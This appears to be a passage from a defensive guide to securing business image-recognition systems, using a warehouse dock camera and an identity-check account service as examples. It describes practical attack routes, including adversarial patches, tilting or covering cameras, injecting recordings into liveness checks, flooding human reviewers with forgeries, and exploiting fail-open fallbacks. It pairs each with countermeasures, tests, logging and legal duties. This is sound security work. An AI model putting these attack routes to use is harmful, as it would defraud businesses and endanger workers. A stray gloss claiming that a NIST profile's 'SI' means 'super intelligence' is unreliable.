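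Obadinma and colleagues measured how far attacks on a model's confidence carry over between two designs, a conventional network called ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT). When they gave ResNet images designed to make the ViT less confident, ResNet's average confidence fell from 91.6 per cent to 78 or 72.9 per cent, depending on the attack method. Attacking ResNet directly lowered it to 46.5 per cent, so using a different model reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

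The researchers then averaged the outputs of the two models, a simple form of ensemble. The same kind of attack lowered the ensemble's confidence from 92 per cent to 70.8 or 63.7 per cent, depending on the test. In the test with the lower figure, the calibration error stayed below five percentage points, meaning that average confidence differed from accuracy by less than that. Accuracy must therefore have dropped below 70 per cent, so the ensemble's lower confidence reflected an increase in mistakes.

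Two cameras help if an attack that works on one is unlikely to work on the other. A patch designed to be seen from the front may fail from the side, as Yuan and Zhang's scene tests suggest. But a backdoor in a detector affects both cameras if they both use that detector, and an intruder on the network may be able to replace both streams.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can amplify the effect of an attack on perception. They are writing about vehicles and robots, where one model's output passes directly to planning and control with little human oversight. If the dock's software averaged the scores of two cameras, a very confident wrong score from one could outweigh a correct but less confident score from the other. Stopping the belt when either camera detects a person avoids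 this, but an attacker then needs to fool only one camera to cause a needless stop.

### Human review

Many businesses rely on an employee to catch the model's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking, weakens this control. Obadinma and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on an AI system when it showed high confidence. An attack that raises a model's confidence may therefore mislead the employee too.

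In user studies by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), a few confident errors were enough to damage people's trust in a system and their performance with it. Reviewers can therefore trust a system too much until they notice its mistakes, and too little afterwards. The studies concern people who work with AI in general, so they don't measure how much worse a review team performs under attack.

An attacker can create time pressure deliberately. The 1,445 refusals in the example month take about 96 hours to review at four minutes each. If a fraudster adds 5,000 crude forgeries that all fail the automatic check, employees working the same hours have 54 seconds per case. The fraudster can then include a few good forgeries and hope that a tired reviewer approves one. Rushed decisions can also contaminate the model later if the service uses them as training labels.

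The service can reduce this risk in several ways:

- It can group similar applications, so that one employee handles 5,000 near-identical forgeries as a single incident.
- It can review the cases with the largest possible losses first.
- It can hold applications when the queue is too long, instead of approving those that have waited past a deadline.
- It can ask employees for their own judgement before they see the model's score.

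Managers can measure reviewers' performance by adding known forgeries to the queue without telling them which they are. If reviewers catch 90 per cent on a quiet day and 60 per cent on a busy one, the business can use both figures in its cost rule. Known forgeries also give reviewers something to find when real attacks are rare. They should be as good as the ones fraudsters submit, because catching obvious fakes is little evidence that reviewers would catch a real attack.

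### The Baltimore County gun alert

An alert can lead to a harmful action even when the reviewers decide correctly. On 20 October 2025, police officers drew their guns on students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI system flagged one of them as possibly armed. The 16-year-old had been eating a bag of crisps, and nobody had tried to fool the system.

The system, made by Omnilert, searches school camera images for guns. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, an Omnilert spokesperson said the company's monitoring team had reviewed the image, judged that it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school district.

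Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the next step. Trained safety staff review each alert and either validate it, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it. Other employees receive the alerts and cancellations only for awareness. The district also published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system issues an alert for review. |
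| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

According to the official timeline, the district cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, although a later CBS News story can be read as saying that the cancellation came after police had searched the student. In those 17 minutes, a doubtful detection that three people had rejected became an unqualified report of a person with a weapon.

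Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, The Baltimore Banner reports. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

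The four students' lawsuit, filed in November 2026, alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the responding officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that the complaint puts the alert's confidence rating at 90 per cent. No court has ruled on these claims.

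The district's system was known to produce many false alarms. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* describes the other 99 per cent as false positives, which slightly overstates the finding, because a correctly detected object might still not require police.

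Omnilert argues that its system should send anything that could be a gun to trained people, since missing a real one is the worst outcome. The cost rule supports this for a review, which takes a minute or two. It doesn't support sending armed officers in response to an unreviewed alert, because that is far more harmful when the alert is false. Once a recipient could pass the picture on, the threshold for a police response was effectively the same as for a review.

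The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the district loses control over alerts once the police are involved. Investigators couldn't verify the district's claim that administrators had received in-person training because there were no attendance logs.

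Technical changes would reduce the reliance on memory. The district could wait until reviewers had validated an alert before sending it to other staff. If the alert was later cancelled, a cancellation notice could replace the picture at the original link, so that anyone who opened it would see the current status. The police dispatcher could also check that status before sending anyone. A business needs the same safeguards when employees forward the results of an image check by email or text, because cancelling an alert in the software doesn't remove a screenshot from somebody's phone.

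### Fail-open and fail-closed

Sometimes the image system produces no trustworthy result, for example when the camera is covered, the server is down or the result misses its deadline. A fail-open system then allows the action and a fail-closed system refuses it, and an attacker can exploit either policy. Gu and colleagues list this fallback policy among the properties that determine whether a slow model becomes a failed system.

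| System | Fail-open | How an attacker uses it | Fail-closed | How an attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | The belt keeps running | Covers the lens and crosses the zone without stopping the belt | The belt stops | Causes repeated stops to halt deliveries, or until workers bypass the system |
| Account service | The service approves applications without the missing check | Overloads the liveness test and submits forgeries while it is down | The service holds or refuses every application | Keeps the test overloaded so that the business loses customers |

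The dock should fail closed, because losing money to a stopped belt is better than risking an injury from a moving one. Its controller should require a regular "zone clear" message and stop the belt when the messages cease, so that a cut cable stops it just as a detected person would. The operator has to plan for needless stops. After the third in an hour, for instance, a supervisor could inspect the camera instead of pressing restart, and use a barrier or a guard to keep people out while the system is down.

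The account service should also fail closed, but it has milder options than refusal. It can save the application and finish the check an hour later, or direct the applicant to a branch. If it opens a limited account in the meantime, it should set the limits as if the applicant were a fraudster, because attackers will try to cause outages if outages give them accounts.

A business should also look for hidden fail-open behaviour. The account service might be set to refuse bad scores but have no rule for missing ones, and a programming error could cause a missing score to be read as zero risk. The simplest test is to disconnect each component in turn and see what the system does.

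### Evidence that the attacker can't change with a picture

A second source of evidence is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. The dock could add a mat that detects weight in the danger zone. Suppose the camera misses 10 per cent of people and the mat misses 2 per cent. If the belt stops when either detects someone, and their errors are independent, the system misses 0.2 per cent. A patch on a jacket that always defeats the camera raises this only to 2 per cent, because it doesn't affect the mat.

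A rule that stops the belt only when the camera and the mat agree would let the thief defeat the whole system by defeating the camera. Such a rule is tempting because it reduces needless stops.

For payments and claims, other records can serve the same purpose as the mat. A bank can compare a payment with the customer's transaction history, and the insurer in the Florida motorcycle case found the date of the crash in police records. A new account has no history, but the account service can check how long the applicant has had the same phone number.

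Suppose that 60 per cent of genuine applicants and 5 per cent of attackers have had their number for at least three years. Applying this to the 1,445 refused applications divides them into two groups:

| Phone number | Genuine | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three years old | 597 | about 23 | 4% |
| Newer | 398 | about 427 | 52% |

At a threshold of 1 per cent, employees should still review both groups, but they can start with the one in which half the applications are fraudulent. The advantage lasts only while old numbers are hard to get. If criminals start buying them, the service has to measure the percentages again.

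### Delays, loss limits and reversible actions

A business can also reduce the loss from a wrong decision. The account service could let new customers receive money immediately but limit their outgoing payments to $200 in total until it has more evidence. If this reduces the loss per fraudulent account from $2,000 to $200, the 50 successful attacks in the example month cost $10,000 instead of $100,000.

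The limit also changes the cost rule. With a possible loss of $200, a $20 review is worthwhile only if the chance that the applicant is an attacker is above 20/220, or about 9 per cent. Among the refused applicants with older phone numbers, 4 per cent are attackers, so the service could approve this group without a review. It would save about $12,400 in employees' time and lose about $4,500 to fraud.

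The limit also burdens honest customers. If 1 per cent of the 98,505 correctly approved customers leave because of it, and each would have brought in $50, the service loses about $49,000. That is less than the $90,000 the limit saves, but the loss could exceed the savings if the limit were stricter or each customer were worth more.

A delay is useful only if someone can discover the fraud before the delay ends. Holding a large transfer for three days gives the service time to notify the passport's real owner at a known address, but if nobody checks anything during that time, the hold only postpones the loss. Fraudsters can also wait, so the service should raise a customer's limit because of new evidence, such as regular salary payments, not just because 30 days have passed.

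The same principle applies to other image checks. A shop can give store credit for a vase that looks broken and pay cash after the customer returns it. An insurer can send a repairer instead of money, so a fraudster with an undamaged car receives no payout. The dock's belt can slow down on weak evidence and stop on stronger evidence, provided the slower speed is safe for a person in the zone.

Limits on each account don't cap the total loss. If 500 attackers have five tries each and 205 succeed, the service can still lose $41,000 with a $200 limit per account, and one gang may control most of the accounts. The service also needs to limit the total paid out to accounts that share a device or send money to the same recipient, and the total payments from new accounts each day. An attacker who learns the daily limit could use it up to block honest customers' payments, so when the limit is reached,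 an employee should look for the connected accounts and release payments from the others.

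## Choosing, testing and being accountable for controls

Few businesses can pay for every control that would help, so the order in which they buy them matters. For example, a detector that resists printed patches adds almost no protection at a dock where anyone can push the camera aside.

### Deciding what to protect first

A business can set its priorities by listing each decision its system makes, the loss if that decision is wrong, and the easiest way for an attacker to make it wrong. It then looks for one control that blocks that attack and another that limits the loss if the first fails. The table shows this for the two example deployments.

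| Wrong decision | Loss | Cheapest route | Control that blocks it | Control that limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock: the belt runs with a worker in the zone | $500,000 for an injury | Tilt the camera | Lamp check, regular dummy test | Weight mat |
| Dock: the belt stops for no reason | $10, plus pressure to bypass the system | Cover the lens | Camera mounted out of reach | Supervisor inspects the camera after the third stop |
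| Dock: the software reports an empty floor during a theft | Value of the goods | Walk behind a stack of boxes | Second camera at another angle | Weight mat, locked store for valuable goods |
| Account service: approves an impostor with a stolen passport | $2,000 | Inject a recording of the owner | Device checks in the app | $200 payment limit, notice to the passport's owner |
| Account service: approves an altered document | $2,000 | Upload an edited picture | Passport chip signature | Payment limit across linked accounts |
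| Account service: refuses an honest customer | $300 | Flood the reviewers with crude forgeries | Limits per device and document | Grouped review, a second try |
| Account service: opens a malicious file | Every stored passport photo | Use a published flaw in an old decoder | Patch deadline, short list of formats | Isolated decoder |

In the last row, the system decides to open a stranger's file without anyone approving it first, though this isn't a business decision in the usual sense.

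An attacker can use any of these routes without access to the model's internals. Once the operator has fixed the camera in place, the easiest way to cause an injury or commit a theft may be through the camera's default password, and the next easiest may be a printed patch. The business should therefore redo the table after each major change.

If a cell in the last column is empty, the business depends on the first control never failing. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* compares layered controls to slices of cheese whose holes rarely line up. The comparison suits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker looks for the place where the holes do line up. For example, a fraudster who controls his phone's operating system may defeat the device check and the liveness test with the same tool.

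The value of a control also depends on the controls already in place. Suppose that 30 of the 50 successful attacks in the example month used injection, 15 used altered documents and five used calculated pixel changes. A device check that stops 80 per cent of the injections prevents 24 bad accounts and saves $48,000. Hardening the forgery model against pixel changes saves at most $10,000. If the service already limits new accounts to $200, these savings fall to $4,800 and at most $1,000, and a device check that costs $6,000 a month costs more than it saves.

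Even these figures are optimistic, because some of the fraudsters who fail will switch to altered documents. If half of the 24 succeed that way, the device check has prevented only 12 losses.

### A formal threat analysis of a pedestrian detector

Zhang and colleagues did a more systematic analysis of this kind on a pedestrian detector for uses such as self-driving cars. They used STRIDE, a method of checking each part of a system for six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying or hiding an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have).

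They divided the detector into 16 parts and rated how likely each threat was for each part. Only six of the 96 ratings were high. Five concerned the source of the raw images or the data flow that brings them in, and the sixth was denial of service against the step that runs the finished detector. The ratings are expert judgements and don't always match the text, which describes a high risk of adversarial images at that step, while the table rates tampering there as medium.

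The team then chose ten controls: encryption, access control, adversarial training, input validation, checksums and signatures, backup systems, denial-of-service protection, multi-factor login, enforced policies, and audit logs.

The attack experiments covered much less. The researchers trained the detector on 2,975 street pictures from German cities and tested it on 500 others. In one attack, they moved about 10 per cent of the pedestrian labels onto objects such as trees and streetlights. The other two attacks were FGSM and DeepFool. DeepFool searches for the smallest pixel change that alters the model's answer. The defended version combined adversarial training with three other training techniques. The table shows the miss rate for pedestrians who appeared fairly large and mostly unobstructed in the pictures.

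| Attack | No defence | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| False labels in training | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences clearly helped, but the percentages don't apply directly to the dock. They are averages over settings that allow between one false detection per 100 images and one per image. At 30 frames a second, even the strictest setting would produce a false detection about every three seconds. The dock would need a stricter one, which would make the detector miss more people.

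The controls also raised average processing time from 39 to 47 milliseconds per frame on an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-centre processor, and monitoring needed another 2.3 gigabytes of memory. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the delay to adversarial training, but that shouldn't slow the finished model. Their input checks take five to eight milliseconds per frame and could explain the whole delay. A compressed version of the model reduced the overhead to 8 per cent and kept 94 per cent of the robustness.

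Stronger protection reduced accuracy more. In a separate comparison without attacks, the miss rate was 11.3 per cent with no defence, 16.35 per cent with adversarial training, and 23.65 per cent when the researchers doubled the size of the changes used in training.

The study describes no tests with printed patches, a real camera or an attacker who had adapted to the defences. It doesn't test denial of service either, although that accounts for two of the six high ratings. The attack experiments left out eight of the ten controls, including encryption and access control. Adversarial training with early stopping sometimes worked as well as the full combination, or better. The results are therefore better evidence for adversarial training than for the wider framework. The framework also assigns security work to eight specialised roles, which a small firm would have to merge.

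### Testing the whole system

An end-to-end security test puts something in front of the real camera and checks what happens to the belt or the bank account. Feeding image files to the model can't reveal attacks that exist only in the camera's picture. Gupta and Passerone describe one in which flickering LEDs put stripes into the image of a traffic sign. The stripes appear because the camera records the picture row by row, and a person looking at the sign sees nothing unusual. In another, reflective patches on a sign take effect only when headlights shine on them at night.

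At the dock, testers could pull a dummy through the danger zone while a light barrier records when it enters. They would measure how long after entry the stop signal reaches the controller and count how often that delay is within 450 milliseconds. The test should use the installed camera, lens, compression settings and computer, with every other camera on that computer running. It should also include night lighting, a covered lens, a cut cable and replayed footage.

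The number of trials limits what the operator can conclude. If all 300 dummy crossings stop the belt in time, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for similar crossings is below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 crossings without a failure. Neither result shows how often the belt would fail to stop during an attack.

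The operator should therefore also hire people to defeat the system. They need the model, the thresholds and a description of every defence so that they can adapt their attacks. A useful report gives the easiest attack that worked, how many hours it took and how often it worked when repeated. A buyer learns more from "No successful attack in five days by two people with full access" than from "99 per cent of attacks blocked".

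For the account service, testers use their own phones, the public version of the app and test identities. The service records the model's score for each attempt, whether an account opens and how much money could leave it. Ranking configurations by accuracy alone can favor the one that loses more money. Suppose one configuration stops 190 of 200 attacks but doesn't limit new customers' spending, and the ten accounts that open lose $20,000 in total. Another stops only 180 but limits each account to $200, so 20 accounts lose $4,000 in total. The test should also include genuine applicants so that the service can count the cost of wrongly refusing them.

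Pass marks need the same care. Zhang and colleagues propose releasing a model only if it keeps at least 80 per cent of its normal performance under attack. If performance means the share of people found, a detector that normally finds 90 people in every 100 could pass while finding only 72 under attack, missing 28 instead of ten.

Tests can cause harm, so the dock's operator should disconnect the belt's motor or keep people behind a barrier during a test. Test forgeries must be kept out of the training data, and the testers need written permission from any cloud supplier whose systems they will attack.

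Changes outside the model are also a reason to test again. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, draft US guidance, that the effect of even a small change to an AI system may be impossible to predict without testing. A camera update that alters compression can affect the dock's detector as much as new model weights can. The operator could run a short, fixed set of tests after every change, and the full test once a year or when the model changes.

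### What to record

After an incident, investigators need to know what the system received, what it did with it and why. For each decision, the account service should record:

- a hash, or checksum, of the file exactly as it arrived
- the small image the model received
- the versions of the model and the resizing software
- the scores and the thresholds in force at that moment
- the time at which each stage started and finished
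- the decision, and the name of any employee who changed it

Megas and colleagues recommend logging detection thresholds. A score of 0.48 in last year's log is of little use if nobody knows whether the threshold at the time was 0.45 or 0.5.

A hash can show that a stored file is the one the customer sent, but it can't recreate a lost image or find near-copies of a forgery, so the service still needs the images.

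Saving every video frame is impractical. The dock's resized frames, at 50 kilobytes each, would take up 130 gigabytes a day, while the scores and times, at 200 bytes per frame, take up about half a gigabyte. The operator can keep the scores and times for every frame, all images from the last two days, and older images only from stops, faults and a random sample.

The log should be kept on a separate system where the image server can add entries but not change or delete them. Otherwise an intruder who removes "person" boxes can also remove the evidence.

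Logging creates privacy risks. A folder of processed selfies and passports is a second copy of the data that thieves want most. The dock's log shows when each worker crossed the floor, and a manager may be tempted to use it to measure breaks. The business can reduce these risks by encrypting the images, letting only investigators open them and deleting them sooner than the logged numbers. It should also record the log's purpose and refuse other uses.

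Deleting images can also hinder investigations. If the service deletes them after 30 days and most identity theft is discovered after 60, the images will usually be gone when investigators need them. The service should measure how long discovery takes in its own cases and set the retention period accordingly, instead of keeping everything in case it proves useful.

### Responding to an incident

Many incidents begin with a complaint, such as a call from a woman who has received a bank card she never applied for. The service first has to stop further losses, for example by having employees review all documents of the same type. Staff should copy a server's logs, memory and model file before restoring it, because restoration can destroy the evidence.

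Rolling back to an earlier model won't help if that model has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues recommend also preparing a "safe mode" model that gives up some performance for security, but Megas and colleagues point out that building a resistant model may take a lot of work. The response plan therefore needs to include a way for the business to operate without the model, such as manual review at the account service or a guard at the dock.

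The next task is to review past decisions. Suppose the service discovers that forged cards from one country have been passing for two and a half months. It approved about 246,000 applications in that time, and checking them all at four minutes each would take about 16,000 hours. Using its log, the service can narrow the review to the 1,250 applications that involved that type of card, which would take about 83 hours. Employees can start with the images that look most like the known forgery.

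The service should freeze payments from suspicious accounts, contact the real owners of the documents and remove the forgeries from the training data. It should also offer a new check to any applicants wrongly refused because of the fault. At the dock, the operator can compare the mat's log with the camera's to find previously unnoticed misses, when the mat registered a person and the camera didn't.

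A business can rehearse an incident investigation inexpensively by having a manager pick an application approved four months ago and ask the team to find the model version, the threshold and the processed image within an hour. If the team can't, the log isn't adequate for investigating a real incident.

### What the frameworks ask

The four main frameworks serve different purposes, and only one is written as a list of requirements. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks and discusses the limits of known defences. A business can use it to check that its threat model covers poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks, but can't be certified against it. MITRE's ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attackers' techniques and possible countermeasures. A team can use it to find attack routes it has overlooked, but the number of entries for a technique is weak evidence of how often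 criminals use it.

The draft profile by Megas and colleagues applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each desired outcome. For securing AI systems, it gives priority 1 to logging, keeping data inventories and monitoring outside suppliers. It gives priority 2 to protected, tested backups of models, clean training data and settings.

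These priorities are general, and an image system may need a different order. The draft gives data in transit priority 3 because ordinary security practice already covers it. At the dock, however, the cable between camera and computer is one of the easier places to substitute old footage. The draft is also not final. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which carries the project's new name, still listed it as under review after public comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence".)

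ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard with 13 principles that run from design to disposal. It distinguishes duties, which it marks "shall", from recommendations, marked "should". The duties most relevant to an image system include:

- analysing threats and designing the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures
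- keeping an inventory of models, data and other assets, including how they depend on one another
- giving the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs
- repeating evaluations of released models before using them
- testing the system before deployment, with the developer's support
- logging the actions of users and the system
- creating, testing and maintaining plans for incidents and recovery

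ETSI recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers and treating a major update as a new model that needs new tests. Both would be sensible requirements for the dock. The standard sets no acceptable error rate and has no specific rules for cameras, so a supplier could meet it with a detector that is still too easy to fool. A buyer should ask for the test results as well as the statement of conformity.

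### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity appropriate to their purpose. Where relevant, providers must address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also address feedback loops like the one in the account service's monthly retraining.

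As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A supplier that now advertises "Article 15 compliance" is therefore describing its preparations for these duties.

Neither example deployment clearly counts as high-risk. The Act lists several uses of biometrics as high-risk but excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, which is the purpose of the account service's face comparison. The dock's detector performs a safety function, but its status depends on how EU law treats the machine it controls. Both businesses should get legal advice on this well before the deadlines.

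The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as network cameras and recorders. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act's main security requirements apply from December 2027. A warehouse that only uses a camera does not have to report under the Act, but it should ask the manufacturer to warn it at the same time as the authorities.

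Data-protection law already applies in full. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security that matches the risk, and *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* notes that this applies both when a business designs a system and when it uses one. If a breach of personal data is likely to put people at risk, the business must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The theft of stored passport photos would almost certainly have to be reported.

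The GDPR gives biometric data special protection when a business uses it to identify a particular person. A photograph alone doesn't normally count as biometric data, but the measurements that software extracts to compare two faces do. The account service will usually need the applicant's explicit consent, which must be freely given, so it should offer an alternative such as a visit to a branch. The dock's detector only detects that someone is present, without identifying them, so its footage is still personal data but ordinarily not biometric data.

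Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Automatically refusing someone a bank account may well be such a decision. Where the law allows these decisions because of a contract or explicit consent, the applicant can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. An employee who approves every refusal without looking at the case doesn't meet that last requirement. The reviewer needs the authority, time and evidence to reach a different answer.

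### When the parts come from different suppliers

Suppose a camera manufacturer releases an update that compresses the dock's video more heavily. The detector, which another company tested on sharper pictures, starts to miss people in dark clothing. When it detects nobody, a third company's decision software treats the floor as clear and runs the belt, which injures a worker. Each supplier can show that its own product worked as specified, but nobody had tested the three together.

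An injured worker will probably claim first against the operator, which as the employer has to provide safe machinery. An applicant whose passport photo leaks will complain to the service that collected it. Both businesses may recover money from a supplier later, but they can't pass on their own legal duties by contract.

New EU product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, give injured people another way to seek compensation. The rules treat software as a product, and for products sold after that date, an injured person may claim against the maker of the complete product or of a defective component. The operator can't claim under these rules for lost deliveries.

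Responsibility can also shift when a business adapts an AI system it bought or uses it for a new purpose. Under ETSI's definitions, a company that deploys a model in its own infrastructure is a system operator. If it also adapts the model, it is a developer too and has the duties of both roles. Similarly, under the AI Act, a warehouse that buys software for counting shoppers and uses it to stop a conveyor has changed the software's intended purpose. If the new use is high-risk, the warehouse takes on the provider's obligations.

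In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if the recipient relies heavily on it. A company that sells identity checks may therefore have duties under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though its client opens or refuses the account.

One party has to be responsible for the end-to-end result. That can be an integrator or the business itself, but the contract should name it and give it the right to test all the parts together. The contracts with each supplier should also cover the following:

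- **Changes:** notice before any update to the model, camera software or image processing, and access to the previous version for a fixed period.
- **Flaws:** a list of software components, a deadline for reporting vulnerabilities, and a date until which the supplier will provide security updates.
- **Evidence:** test results for the exact version and settings supplied, including adaptive attacks and the share of genuine cases the system rejects.
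- **Incidents:** a contact available at all hours, preservation of logs, and help in finding the decisions that a fault affected.
- **Data:** no training on the customer's images without permission, and deletion of the images when the contract ends.

ETSI requires developers to tell system operators about threats the developers can't resolve, a requirement worth repeating in the contract. For example, a detector supplier that knows its model fails above a certain viewing angle should have to tell the dock's operator before someone mounts the camera.

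Liability caps deserve as much attention as the technical terms. Many software contracts limit compensation to one year's fees. If the dock's detector costs $12,000 a year and an injury costs $500,000, the operator bears nearly all of the loss even when the supplier is at fault. The operator can negotiate a higher cap, buy insurance or spend the money on the weight mat, which protects the worker and reduces the operator's financial risk.
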